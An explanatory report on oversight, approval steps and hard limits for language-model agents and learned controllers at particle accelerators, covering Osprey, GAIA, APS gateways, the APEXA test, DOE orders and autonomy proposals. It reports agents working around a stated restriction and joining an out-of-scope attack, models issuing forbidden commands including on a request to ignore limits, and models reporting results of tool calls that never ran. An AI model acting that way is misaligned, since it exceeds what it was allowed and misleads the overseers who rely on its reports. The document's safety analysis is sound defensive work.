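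Other problems appear only when the equipment moves. A reviewer could not have predicted from the code, for example, that the undulator drives would stick while a script collected training data for the beam-size correction. A stuck drive could also produce a false result. If the script plotted the beam size against the requested gap rather than the measured one, the size would stay the same in both directions, and the plot would show no hysteresis. Nothing suggests that this happened in the published scan, but the developers expected to find no hysteresis, so such a result would have looked right to them.

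Osprey asks for approval before a script runs but does not pause between setpoints. Six seconds per point is plenty of time for the script to check that the undulator has reached its setpoint and that the beam is still present, and to stop if either check fails. A reviewer can reject a script that lacks these checks.

### Automation bias and vigilance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task and a computer aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. Some also followed its wrong advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded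 that the bias affects both experts and beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

Watching a script run for an hour tests *vigilance*, the ability to keep paying attention when important events are rare. In Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps.

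These were laboratory tasks, so they cannot show how often accelerator operators would miss an error in a script. In the J-PARC accident, real control-room staff accepted familiar explanations for an unfamiliar event, although this is a single case and involved no learned controller. A language model can supply a plausible explanation for a wrong plan.

A more reliable agent may not make the whole process safer, because reviewers who come to trust it may catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose 5 per cent of scripts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60 per cent of these, so 2 per cent of all scripts run with an error. If a better model halves the error rate to 2.5 per cent but reviewers then catch only 20 per cent of the errors, 2 per cent of all scripts still run with one. These figures are invented, because nobody has published either rate for an accelerator.

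In the sample code in *Human Approval*, every script that writes to the control system gets the same warning, "Code modifies control system setpoints", whether it makes one change or 600. When the agent writes to channels without a script, the request lists each channel and its new value, so the reviewer can check each change.

Osprey presents the plan to the user who made the request. This user understands the experiment's purpose best, but is also likely to share any mistaken assumption in the request. The published descriptions do not require a second reviewer.

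### Approval as a setting

Osprey's documentation describes three general approval modes that a laboratory can choose from. One turns approval off and is meant only for development. Another requires approval for every operation. The third, recommended for production, applies separate rules to each capability. For Python code, a laboratory can require approval for all scripts, only for those that write to the control system, or for none. Operators can also change approval settings during a session by typing a command.

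In the Osprey paper, Hellert and colleagues explain that optional approval keeps sensitive operations visible while allowing full automation where oversight is unnecessary. Operators can type commands to adjust oversight without changing settings for the whole installation. This is useful for tasks such as plotting archived data, but operators are most likely to want fewer interruptions when they are short of time, as the team was before the TT40 accident. The documentation's front page, Osprey Framework, describes human oversight of safety-critical operations as "mandatory", but whether it is depends on how the laboratory configures the software.

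One of the documentation's examples reduces the approval required from operators during the day. The rule applies when the hour is between 9 and 17. Because the code compares only whole hours, the reduced approval lasts until 17:59, though a reader might expect it to end at 17:00. The mistake is harmless in an illustration, but a reviewer could easily miss one like it in a scan script and approve the script.

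Osprey can save a paused task and resume it later, so conditions can also change between approval and execution. The sample code runs exactly the script that the person approved, but it does not check whether the machine is still in the same state. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each approval to a specific device, a specific change and the conditions under which it is valid, then checking these again just before execution. An agent should never treat its memory of an earlier approval as permission for a new action.

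Du and colleagues also report that Osprey now runs at several accelerators and uses a general-purpose coding agent through a web terminal. The published undulator experiment used the earlier design, and most of what is known about Osprey's plan review also comes from that design.

*Lightfall* (2026) describes another agent, which runs X-ray experiments at a synchrotron. The paper treats access control and record-keeping as ways to reduce mistakes and provide accountability, but "not a primary safety mechanism". It assigns that role to device controllers and independent safety systems.

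### GAIA and the ARES tuning test

The developers of the Accelerator Assistant drew on an earlier prototype at DESY. In *GAIA*, Mayet (2024) connected Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available language model, to the control system and electronic logbook of the ARES linac. GAIA could answer questions about recent work, read machine values, contact a human expert by chat and write control scripts. It built the scripts from ready-made actions, such as setting a value or cycling a magnet, which left less room for mistakes than writing them from scratch.

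In one example, Mayet asked GAIA to cycle two magnets and record the result in the logbook. Cycling takes a magnet through a standard sequence of currents to reduce the effects of hysteresis. GAIA displayed its script with the prompt "Do you want to run this code?" The script already contained the logbook message that the magnets "are now cycled". It would log this message regardless of what had happened to the magnets, unless the cycling step stopped the script with an error. The entry's author field listed the operators' account and the scripting toolkit, but not GAIA. A reviewer could have noticed both problems before approving the script.

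Mayet found that small changes to a request sometimes changed the outcome substantially, and that GAIA's intermediate reasoning was sometimes more useful than its final answer. Mayet left measuring the quality of the answers to future work.

GAIA and the Accelerator Assistant use language models mainly to organise work that other software carries out. In their 2025 *Science Advances* study, Kaiser and colleagues tested whether a model could also choose the magnet settings itself. They used the same ARES task, with five magnets and one screen, but ran all the tests in simulation. At each step, the software gave the model a written description of the task and the results so far, and the model replied with new settings.

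The May 2024 preprint of the study covers 14 models and four ways of describing the task. Kaiser and colleagues tested 34 combinations of model and prompt, each in nine runs of up to 50 steps. A run counted as successful if it reduced the error by at least 40 micrometres. This threshold is low, since the average starting error was nearly 2 millimetres. In the earlier ARES trials, the final error itself had to fall below 40 micrometres.

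Only three combinations succeeded in all nine runs, and 16 of the 34 failed even the weakest criterion, success in all three runs of one version of the task. The table compares the best combination with the standard methods.

| Method | Average final error (µm) | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,967 | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best prompt | 962 | 50% |
| Extremum seeking | 457 | 71% |
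| Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 93% |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 16 | 99% |

The best prompt presented the task as finding five numbers that minimise an unknown function, without mentioning an accelerator. Explaining how the magnets worked helped one of the three models tested this way and made the other two worse. The worst combination of model and prompt finished with an average error of about 20 millimetres, ten times the starting value. On a powerful machine, an error that large could mean losing the beam.

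All 14 models are now at least two years old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. An agent that can call an optimiser also does not need to find the settings itself. It could translate an operator's request into a target and a set of limits, then leave the search to Bayesian optimisation or a trained policy. The reviewer would then need to check only the target and the limits, although choosing them well is still difficult.

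### Handing over control at SKIF

An assistant at SKIF, a new synchrotron in Siberia, goes further by taking over control once a person has agreed to its plan, according to a TASS report relayed by 72news.ru. An operator gives the assistant a task in a chat window, and it proposes the plan. Its developers trained it on about a thousand dissertations from the Budker Institute of Nuclear Physics and on the design documents of SKIF's linear accelerator. They developed it on a digital twin and then tested it on real equipment. They plan to extend it to the whole complex, where it would tune and monitor the electron beam and correct the beam's path.

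The news report does not specify whether the operator also approves individual scripts or settings. If the operator approves only the plan, they have less information than the reviewer at the ALS, who can also read the code. The report describes the tests as successful but does not give the number of trials or failures.

The papers on the Accelerator Assistant, Osprey and GAIA do not give an overall error rate either. The 93 per cent accuracy of the ALS channel search covers only one step, and a single successful experiment cannot show how often requests fail. There are no published figures on how often operators rejected a plan or caught a mistake. A laboratory could insert known errors into scripts for a simulated machine and count how many the operators found.

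## Limits enforced outside the agent: the Advanced Photon Source

An operator who approves a script can miss an error in it, so a laboratory also needs limits that hold even when nobody notices the error. The Advanced Photon Source (APS), an electron ring at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, supplies X-rays to dozens of beamlines, the stations where scientists do their experiments. In September 2026, Du and colleagues set out a strategy for language-model agents, based on the agents already working at the APS. The strategy treats an agent as a fallible operator rather than a safety controller. Because the model may misread its instructions, every command should pass through checks that work the same way whatever the model does.

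Instructions alone do not guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents were told to use one permitted method. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they discussed that restriction, worked around it and joined an attack on the company Hugging Face that they recognised as out of scope.

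### The failure behind each measure

The simplest failure is an agent requesting a wrong value. Du and colleagues want the device's firmware or the control layer (software such as EPICS) to enforce limits on travel, speed and exposure time, and to block forbidden combinations of states. Where neither does, developers should write the checks into the *tool*, the program an agent calls to act on an instrument. The software should reject an out-of-range request before anything reaches the hardware.

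An agent may also access a device that has nothing to do with its task. An *EPICS gateway* is a program that relays requests for process variables between clients and the control system, subject to its own access rules. The strategy proposes a dedicated gateway for agents, which would expose a named subset of process variables, read-only by default, and allow writes only to those a particular task needs. Changing the agent's code could not lift these restrictions. The gateway could also log agents' traffic and limit its rate separately from other clients' traffic.

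The APS has long used gateways, and *Gateway Users Guide* (Evans 2005) describes about 60 of them there. Staff in the office building could read the machine's process variables but not write to them, and each experimental team could write only to its own variables. A gateway's rules apply in addition to those in the device controllers, so a mistake in the gateway's rules cannot permit a write that a controller forbids.

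The protection depends on how staff set it up. The agent's computer must have no route to the control network except through the gateway, or a script could bypass it. Staff must also choose the read-only setting. The newer software documented in *PVA Gateway* has a global option that rejects every write, but it is off by default. Evans warns that if the older gateway fails to reread its access rules, it falls back on the default rules instead of keeping the previous ones.

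An agent with low-level access would take an image by moving motors, operating a shutter and collecting data in separate calls, and it could skip one. To guard against sequence errors, Du and colleagues recommend a single tool that accepts the locations and scan steps and leaves the sequence to tested code.

Two programs can conflict even when each works correctly, for example if a scientist moves a motor from a notebook while an agent is using it for a scan. To prevent this, every program, including agents, graphical interfaces and ordinary scripts, should have to hold the same lock before it changes the instrument. A lock inside the agent's own software would not stop the notebook. The shared lock should record which program holds it, expire safely if that program crashes, and be revocable by an operator.

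Rate limits guard against commands that are harmless individually but can cause harm in quick succession. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop that moves a stage 0.1 millimetres per command. At ten commands a second, the stage travels 1 millimetre in a second. At one command every ten seconds, the same distance takes 100 seconds, which gives a person time to react. The strategy recommends rate limits but gives no values.

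The operator's override has to work immediately, and existing machine protection still overrides the agent. An operation may continue after a stop request, so the software should report it as cancelled only after the system running it confirms that it has stopped.

Logs help staff investigate problems that nobody noticed at the time. They should record who made each call, the tool and values used, the result, the state of the lock and any override. Reviewed releases guard against an agent saving a lesson from one session as a procedure and unintentionally changing how the instrument runs the next day. Under the strategy, experts review each new procedure and give it a version number, and staff can return to the previous version if the new one causes trouble.

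### One out-of-range command

Suppose a stage can travel 10 millimetres either way from its centre, and a scientist asks for a position of 2,500 micrometres. The tool expects millimetres, but the agent sends 2,500 instead of 2.5. The table shows three routes this command could take through the recommended layers.

| Layer | Through the tool | By script, channel read-only | By script, channel writable |
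|---|---|---|---|
| Range check in the tool | Refused | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Agent gateway | Not reached | Refused | Passed |
| Common lock | Not reached | Not reached | Passed if the script holds it |
| Limit in the control layer | Not reached | Not reached | Refused |
| Limit switch on the stage | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

By the first route, the agent receives an error and can correct the units. *EAA* (2026) describes an agent program, used at APS beamlines, whose tools return errors for this purpose. By the third route, the gateway lets the command through because its rules restrict which channels an agent may write to, but not which values it may write. The strategy therefore favors limits in firmware or the control layer, since a check in the tool protects only against commands sent through the tool.

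If the agent sent 5 instead of 2.5, the command would pass every layer.

### What the beamlines use today

The strategy combines a description of working systems with recommendations. The table separates them, using the evidence Du and colleagues give.

| Measure | Beamline instruments | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on values | Checks in some tools | Limits for each writable channel |
| Dedicated gateway for agents | Recommended | No deployment reported |
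| Narrow tools | In use | In use for measurements in the injector |
| Common lock | Partial, through a shared queue | No arbitration between agents yet |
| Rate limits | Recommended | No values reported |
| Shared, reviewed procedures | Central catalogue planned | Early catalogue in use |

At one beamline, a user showed the agent overview images of a sample and asked for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary visible in them. The agent fitted a line to the boundary, calculated its centre and made a single call to the scanning tool, which used fixed code to run the scan at the coordinates the model had chosen.

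The tool server BAIT MCP comes closest to the recommended lock. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) BAIT MCP sends every request to the Bluesky Queue Server, existing software that runs scans one at a time. Reads can happen during a scan, but a write needs the same slot as the scan, so the server rejects writes until the scan ends.

This protects the instrument only if every program uses the queue. The server cannot detect an operator moving a motor by hand or another program writing through EPICS directly. BAIT MCP also has no approval step. Its developers left approval to the program that runs the agent, where the operator can see it, but a program without that step will move hardware without review.

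### Agents on the accelerator itself

On the accelerator side, APS staff use Osprey, the framework from the Advanced Light Source, mostly to read and analyze data. Beam-position monitors sometimes drop out of the feedback system that corrects the beam's path because the small computers that serve their readings stop responding. An agent searched two years of archived data, counted each unit's failures, separated brief glitches from real faults and listed the worst units for repair. A system expert checked the procedure before staff packaged it for reuse.

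Another agent looked for the source of a beam motion at 60 hertz, the frequency of the American mains. The power supplies' currents and the beam's turn-by-turn positions change too fast to archive continuously, so the agent set up and fired the trigger that records them. It found a pattern common to one family of magnets, and one power supply that stood out from the others. Staff have scheduled that supply for inspection. Even a diagnosis like this needs some write access, because triggering a recording changes the state of the instruments.

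Staff switched on fast orbit feedback in two sectors of the ring. An agent, which did not operate the feedback, compared the beam's motion before and after the change under similar conditions and found a clear improvement.

Agents change magnet settings in the injector to measure the beam's emittance, which combines its size and spread in angle. The agent chooses a configuration and starts an existing routine, which scans the magnets and returns the result. The Advanced Light Source agent wrote its own scan. Osprey also permits this at the APS, but APS staff currently limit agents' write access to well-defined measurements.

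The accelerator is harder to divide up than the beamlines because it has a single control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on the same beam. Osprey therefore checks each write against a list of allowed channels and each channel's limit. There is no queue for the whole machine. Some process variables show when a program is already changing a piece of hardware, which blocks new automatic procedures from starting, but Osprey does not yet arbitrate between two agents trying to control the same subsystem. Du and colleagues say the lack of arbitration has not mattered in practice because so few agents have write access. They suggest that beamline users might one day shift the beam's path locally for their own experiments, which would make arbitration much more important.

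### The APEXA test

APEXA is an agent at the APS that mainly analyses X-ray diffraction data but can also move beamline motors. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared safety rules in a prompt with the same rules in code. They wrote 50 scenarios that should all end in a refusal, including moves beyond the permitted range, excessive speeds, contradictory commands and requests to ignore the limits. They ran each scenario on simulated motors with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 200 trials.

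With a safety prompt of about 700 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), 15 of the 200 trials produced a forbidden command. Every model failed at least once. Nine of the failures were single moves across more than half of a motor's range, and four were moves to positions outside the range. One came from a request to ignore the limits and one from moving several motors at once.

In the other version, the server checked five things before sending any command: the limit switches, the permitted range, the size of the move, its speed and the duration of any continuous motion. None of the 200 trials produced a forbidden command.

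The figure of zero follows from how the code is written and is not a measured failure rate. Tripathi and colleagues state that it holds "by construction", and their software reproduces it without calling a language model, so another thousand trials of the same scenarios would add almost no information. The count of 15 failures is less certain because it comes from a single run in May 2026. Those failures also vary in seriousness, since a long move within the permitted range may be harmless.

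The test cannot show whether the checks also block legitimate requests. Since refusal was always the right answer, a server that rejected every command would also have scored zero. A fuller test would include legitimate requests. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) mentions a control set of this kind, made up of 631 calibration scripts, none of which were wrongly rejected.

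It is also unclear how narrowly APEXA limits its agent. Du and colleagues describe five specialist agents, each with its own tools, so that the one controlling motors cannot overwrite files. Tripathi and colleagues describe the deployed system as a single agent with access to all 61 tools. The papers may refer to different versions, but only the five-agent design would provide that separation.

### Permitted commands that are wrong for the beam

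In the AWAKE simulations, limits on every magnet did not keep the beam off the wall, and limits on an agent's commands have the same weakness. Suppose two steering magnets can each shift the beam by up to 1 millimetre at a narrow point, and the beam touches the pipe if it moves more than 1.5 millimetres from the centre. If an agent sets both magnets to shift the beam 1 millimetre in the same direction, it obeys both limits but moves the beam 2 millimetres, into the pipe.

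Lowering each limit to 0.75 millimetres prevents this, but it also rules out +1 and −1, a harmless combination that leaves the beam centred. With n magnets, the safe condition is

|a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ| ≤ 1.5

where aᵢ is the shift from magnet i in millimetres. Separate limits can guarantee this only if each is at most 1.5/n, or 0.15 millimetres for ten magnets. Even that assumes the beam starts at the centre. If it is already 1 millimetre off, only 0.5 millimetres remain in that direction, and a limit that ignores the beam's position cannot adjust.

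The APEXA checks would have the same difficulty with two motors whose permitted positions overlap in space, because none of the five compares one motor with another. Similar systems elsewhere are also narrow in scope. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter that protects the hardware of a trapped-ion experiment, for instance by capping radio-frequency power, but does not check whether an experimental sequence makes sense. The mirror-coating system in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* limits the machine without modeling the coating process, so the researchers judge the coatings separately.

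One improvement is to make permission depend on the current state of the equipment. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) would begin with a read-only assistant for a detector at CERN and later add a few bounded commands. Before running a command, the software would check the detector's state and block the command if there were a conflicting alarm or an unexpected beam condition. This check catches only the conditions that engineers thought to list, so an accelerator still depends on its machine protection system for the rest.

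### Credentials, remote models and logbooks

An agent that can read a password can use it in any code it writes, not just through the tools its developers intended. Du and colleagues therefore want credentials to stay inside the service that needs them. They also want the agent's code to run under an account with few privileges, in an environment where it can access only the necessary files and approved services. A faulty script could then damage its own working folder but not the original data. EAA's file-handling tools can run in such an environment, and its Python and command-line tools also require human approval by default.

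The computers that control APS instruments typically sit on an isolated network, while the language model often runs elsewhere. Tripathi and colleagues found that the service relaying requests to the models could drop a tool call without reporting it. Models then reported results for commands that had not run, including tables and file sizes when asked to compare two calibrations. APEXA's software now checks whether a tool ran. If it did not, the software asks the model to try again and, after repeated failures, reports that nothing was executed.

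The opposite failure, in which a motor moves but the reply gets lost, matters more for hardware. The agent may send the command again, and repeating "move 1 millimetre further" doubles the movement, though repeating "go to 3 millimetres" does no harm. Du and colleagues want the software to find out what happened to the original request before sending another. They also want operators to be told, or asked for approval, when an outage makes the system switch to a different model.

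Logbook text raises reliability and security questions. *eLog analysis for accelerators* (2025) describes a search tool that gives a language model old logbook entries and is built into the control framework at the Advanced Light Source. In one case from April 2024, a faulty beam-position monitor caused errors of about 1 millimetre horizontally and 3 millimetres vertically, enough to break the slow orbit feedback. Staff returned the monitor to service on 26 April. An agent that retrieved only the entry about the fault could treat a working monitor as broken. Entries can also be wrong when written, as GAIA's prewritten message about cycled magnets could have been.

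An entry might also contain words that a model mistakes for an instruction, whether or not anyone intended this. The designers of the trapped-ion filter assumed that the agent was not malicious, but they allowed for malformed text in logs and error messages. The filter checks the agent's command, so it does not need to recognise the misleading text. However, it would pass a permitted command based on a false entry, so Du and colleagues recommend taking an instrument's present state from a live or recent reading.

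## Safety rules, safety cases and the proposal for an accelerator run by AI

Laboratories can choose whether to adopt the strategy written at the Advanced Photon Source, but they have less choice about the safety order that the US Department of Energy (DOE) writes into its laboratories' contracts. The order applies whether a person or a program sets the magnets. The current version, DOE's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), is Order 420.2E, which replaced 420.2D on 5 August 2026. It doesn't mention software or artificial intelligence, so laboratories have to work out for themselves how it applies to a learned controller.

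### What the US order requires

DOE issued an earlier accelerator order in 1992. According to *Safety of Department of Energy accelerators*, the intention was to make accelerators about as safe as reactors without the rigidity of the nuclear rules. The present order still leaves most of the method to the laboratories and makes no technical standard compulsory. It exempts machines of 10 MeV or less, and simple ones whose hazards stay within the local work area, from most of its requirements. Other accelerators need four things before they run:

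- A *safety assessment document* describes the machine, analyses the hazards specific to accelerators and sets out the controls that reduce them.
- An *accelerator safety envelope* lists the limits and controls that must be in place during operation. DOE has to approve it.
- An *unreviewed safety issue process* checks whether a proposed change or an unexpected discovery involves a hazard that the first two documents do not adequately cover.
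- A *readiness review* confirms that the equipment, staff and procedures are ready.

The envelope includes the *credited controls*, which the safety analysis found essential for protecting workers, the public and the environment. Jefferson Lab's *CEBAF-LERF Accelerator Safety Envelope* (2025) covers CEBAF, a large electron accelerator in Virginia. Its credited controls include concrete and earth shielding, the personnel protection system and a minimum number of staff. When the beam can travel through most of the machine, a crew chief and an operator must be on site, with at least one in the control room. Running with fewer qualified people violates the envelope, and the beam must then stop in the affected part of the machine.

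DOE's local manager normally approves the safety envelope. If a credible accident could still expose someone at the site boundary to more than 10 millisieverts with the controls working, a more senior official decides instead. The estimated boundary dose from the 2013 accident at J-PARC was about 59,000 times lower than that threshold.

The definition of a credited control does not include protecting the machine. A controller that could make the beam cut open its pipe, as the stray protons did at TT40, might therefore need no DOE approval if the shielding and interlocks still protected people. The laboratory would have to manage that risk under its own machine-protection rules.

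A laboratory stays bound by the old order until its contract changes. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists the new order with the date 18 August 2026. DOE was revising many other rules at the same time. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) states that about 58 directives were revised or cancelled in the first phase, and that aligning the laboratory's own policies is expected to take weeks and months.

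One of the changes affects how laboratories review new software. Under 420.2D, DOE had to approve each laboratory's process for reviewing changes. Berkeley Lab lists a "DOE-approved" process among the old requirements, and UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge, planned to submit its process for approval. Under the new order, a laboratory only has to notify DOE when it revises the process, so it could change the questions it asks about learned controllers without DOE's agreement.

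### Write access to ten magnets

Under Berkeley Lab's *Unreviewed Safety Issue (USI) Process* (2024), written for the old order, staff first ask whether other DOE-approved safety programmes already deal completely with the hazard of a proposed change. If not, they ask whether the change would weaken a control discussed in the safety assessment, and whether it would create a new accelerator hazard or alter an existing one. A yes to either question leads to a formal evaluation. The change needs DOE approval only if the evaluation finds a hazard that the envelope does not adequately cover, or if the change would exceed the envelope's limits. Temporary changes, even one-day trials, also need screening.

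Suppose a laboratory gives a learned controller write access to ten steering magnets. The outcome depends on what the controller could do with them.

| What the access allows | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Settings that operators already use, on a line shielded for the loss of the full beam at any point | No formal evaluation |
| Settings that could send the beam towards thinner shielding | Evaluation, because a hazard changes |
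| Control of a magnet that the personnel protection system uses to keep the beam out of an occupied area | Evaluation, because a control may become weaker |
| Operation without the staff that the envelope requires | DOE approval |
| Operation above the beam current that the envelope permits | DOE approval |

Most tuning controllers would probably fall in the first row, since they choose among settings that an operator could already enter. But the screening also has to cover the operator's other tasks. If the safety assessment relies on an operator to notice rising losses and reduce the beam, a controller that takes over the tuning could weaken that safeguard even if every setting it chooses is permitted.

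Berkeley Lab lets staff replace equipment with an equivalent item without a formal evaluation if the item meets the same requirements and the assessment's assumptions still hold. A retrained network may not qualify as equivalent, because it has the same inputs and outputs as the old one but may produce different settings. Retraining doesn't affect an assessment that relies on hardware to limit any controller. But if the assessment relies on tests of one particular network, every retrained version counts as a new change, which would be unworkable for the constantly updated beam-size correction at the Advanced Light Source.

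Staff may also discover a problem after the controller is running. In Berkeley Lab's examples, an unexpected hole in the shielding requires an evaluation, but a worker without a hard hat under a crane does not. A controller found running the beam outside the assessed conditions would, like the hole, require an evaluation. The laboratory would have to suspend the affected operation if this could credibly create a hazard that the envelope does not adequately cover.

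J-PARC in Japan has a lower threshold. Under the "caution" rule it adopted after the 2013 accident, any ambiguous event is enough reason to stop. This rule suits learned controllers better, because the first sign of trouble may be an odd choice of settings that nobody can yet connect with a hazard. It would also mean losing more beam time, since a controller that works well can make choices that operators find odd.

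### Standards for safety functions

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed, such as an interlock that cuts off the beam. The general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by four integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest fewer than one per 100 million hours. The software part of the standard's 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three higher levels.

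A learned controller could not reach even the lowest level on its operating record alone. If it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, its rate of such failures could be as high as about 3/T per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours would therefore take 300,000 hours without one. At 5,000 hours of beam a year, that is 60 years, during which neither the controller nor the machine could change.

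More specific guidance comes from two international standards bodies in a technical report known as TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It distinguishes three uses of AI:

- AI forms part of a safety function. The fault predictor at the Spallation Neutron Source would do so if staff connected it to the abort system and relied on it.
- AI controls the equipment, and conventional safety functions protect against its mistakes. Most learned controllers at accelerators fit this description.
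- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

The second arrangement avoids the 60-year problem because the conventional protection, rather than the controller, has to meet the integrity level. Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* points out that the guidance is not binding, and DOE's order doesn't require laboratories to follow it.

A successor, TS 22440, is still in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, describes its scope as covering the same three uses. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to contain requirements. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

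### Tennant's proposal for an AI operator

Under the second arrangement, AI could in principle run most of an accelerator as long as the protection stayed conventional. Tennant (2026), in *Toward a Fully Autonomous, AI-Native Particle Accelerator*, proposes this as a long-term goal. Tennant works at Jefferson Lab, and the paper, dated 12 February, sets out a research programme without new experiments. It divides the change into three stages:

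| Stage | Who runs the machine | Work leading towards it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | People, with AI tools added to existing systems | Already under way |
| AI-augmented | People and AI together, in systems designed for both | Begins in the next 2 to 5 years, completed in 5 to 10 |
| AI-autonomous | AI, with people supervising | More than 10 years |

The first stage already exists at CERN. The magnet supplies of the Super Proton Synchrotron carry a 50 hertz ripple from the mains, which causes beam losses. Kain reports that a form of Bayesian optimisation that also models time now adds a cancelling signal to one magnet circuit whenever the ring accelerates ions, and that this has increased the number of ions that get through by more than 15 per cent. Kain's project aims to at least halve the maintenance effort wherever its automation is used, and treats on-site human intervention at future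 colliders as a last resort.

Tennant expects full autonomy mainly at new facilities. There, designers could choose the instruments together with the rest of the machine, so that the AI gets the measurements it needs. This might have prevented the difficulties at COSY, where the policy had no measurement of the beam's angle. Hardware would also have to be easy to replace, perhaps by robots. Replacing a superconducting cavity is much harder than replacing a power supply, because it may require breaking the vacuum and realigning the parts.

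People would set priorities, approve major decisions and keep final authority over choices that affect safety. In one of Tennant's examples, a supervisor tells the system to favour experiments in one hall for 48 hours and keep another hall on standby. In a second example, the system detects a cooling fault and gives the supervisor a choice between cutting the beam power by 20 per cent and shutting down the affected module. The supervisor would need enough time and knowledge to choose, but might have gone years without practice in running the machine.

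Jefferson Lab's present safety envelope would not allow CEBAF to run with an empty control room. It specifies how many people must be present and where, but not how much of the tuning they must do, so a qualified operator could sit there while AI did the tuning. That operator would satisfy the staffing rule, but would be doing long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly.

Tennant would keep the existing machine protection and software interlocks. If an AI component crashes or its output is uncertain, control should pass to a proven conventional algorithm or the machine should go to a safe standby state. Uncertainty is harder to detect than a crash because a model can be confident and wrong, like the virtual diagnostic in the ARES example. The fallback would then not start until something else revealed the error. A facility designed around AI from the beginning would also have to build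 and maintain the conventional algorithm, although it would rarely use it.

Tennant wants to compare the AI's decisions with operators' decisions continuously, especially early on. This would catch some strange choices, but agreement with operators is a poor measure of safety when the operators are wrong, as they were at J-PARC.

Tennant asks what would count as adequate testing for a system that controls a billion-dollar facility, and how to validate the system's response to a fault that has never occurred before. Tennant calls for rigorous testing, formal verification and new standards but does not specify what evidence would be enough to certify such a system.

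### The BASE scale

Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, goes further on this point. The paper proposes the BASE scale for experiments at large shared facilities, such as X-ray and neutron sources:

| Level | Name | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Nothing |
| 1 | Scripted | Nothing, because it follows a fixed sequence |
| 2 | Reflexive | How to adjust the equipment, from simple readings |
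| 3 | Heuristic | Which features to measure, using a model of the experiment |
| 4 | Supervisory | The strategy across many samples, subject to a person's veto |
| 5 | Autonomous | Hypotheses and experiments, without people |

Le Houx requires a safety case before a Level 4 system can run a high-value experiment. Level 5 poses an "unacceptable operational risk" at national facilities with many users, because failures are expensive and the experiments vary so much. A system at Level 3 or above may act only within an *operational design domain*, a stated set of conditions such as the type of sample and the range of each motor. Control returns to a person when the experiment falls outside those conditions.

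In Tennant's final stage, supervisors still set the goals and approve major decisions, which is closer to Level 4 than to the Level 5 that Le Houx rejects. On that reading, the two papers are compatible, and an accelerator run by AI would need a safety case.

The scale does not suit accelerators well because it ranks systems by how much interpretation they take over from people, regardless of how much damage they could do. Level 3 is hard to reach mainly because the software must turn raw detector data into a physical picture fast enough to act on it. Le Houx calls for a complete cycle within 10 milliseconds to follow a crack that grows by 1 micrometre per second in steps of 100 nanometres, but sending one 100-megabyte image over a typical fast network takes 80 milliseconds.

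Accelerator controllers mostly use simple readings such as positions and currents, which would put them at Level 2. The optimiser that adjusted magnets on the 1.3-megawatt machine at the Paul Scherrer Institute would rank below a program that chooses which part of a battery particle to X-ray. A rule that requires safety cases from Level 4 upwards would exempt the optimiser, although Le Houx warns that software with control of the beam could cause catastrophic losses. For accelerators, the requirement for a safety case should depend on the harm the controller could cause if its protection failed.

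Le Houx also wants every agent to pass a test on a simulated instrument before it receives write access. If an approved agent later causes damage, the paper assigns liability by calculating how surprising the outcome was to the simulator:

gap = −ln P(outcome)

P is the probability that the simulator assigned to what happened. The facility is liable if the gap exceeds a threshold agreed beforehand, and otherwise the user is. With a threshold of 5, a collision to which the simulator assigned a probability of 10 per cent gives a gap of 2.3, so the user is liable for ignoring the warning. A collision with a probability of 0.1 per cent gives a gap of 6.9, so the facility is liable because its simulator was misleading.

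The rule treats a rare outcome as an error in the simulator. If collisions do happen once in 1,000 such moves, the facility is still liable even though the simulator was right. Elsewhere, the paper states that the facility is liable for any unsafe command its hardware fails to reject, which would make it liable for the first collision as well. At an accelerator, the same laboratory usually owns the controller, the simulator and the interlocks, so the practical question is which person is responsible, as it was at TT40.

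### A safety case for one steering controller

Neither paper works through a safety case for an accelerator. The following sketch does so for a trained policy that corrects the path of a proton beam once a second, using ten steering magnets. The machine and all the numbers are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a year of 5,000 hours, the controller causes no damage, no more trips than operators do and no higher total losses |
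| Operating limits | One beam energy and a maximum current; each magnet within 2 amperes of its reference value and changing by at most 0.1 amperes a second; all position monitors working |
| Evidence | Simulated faults, shadow operation, trials at low current, and a proof that the software enforces the magnet limits |
| Independent protection | Loss monitors that stop the beam without using the controller's inputs, with trip limits that the controller cannot change |
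| Fallback | Hand over to the conventional correction, and stop the beam if losses keep rising |
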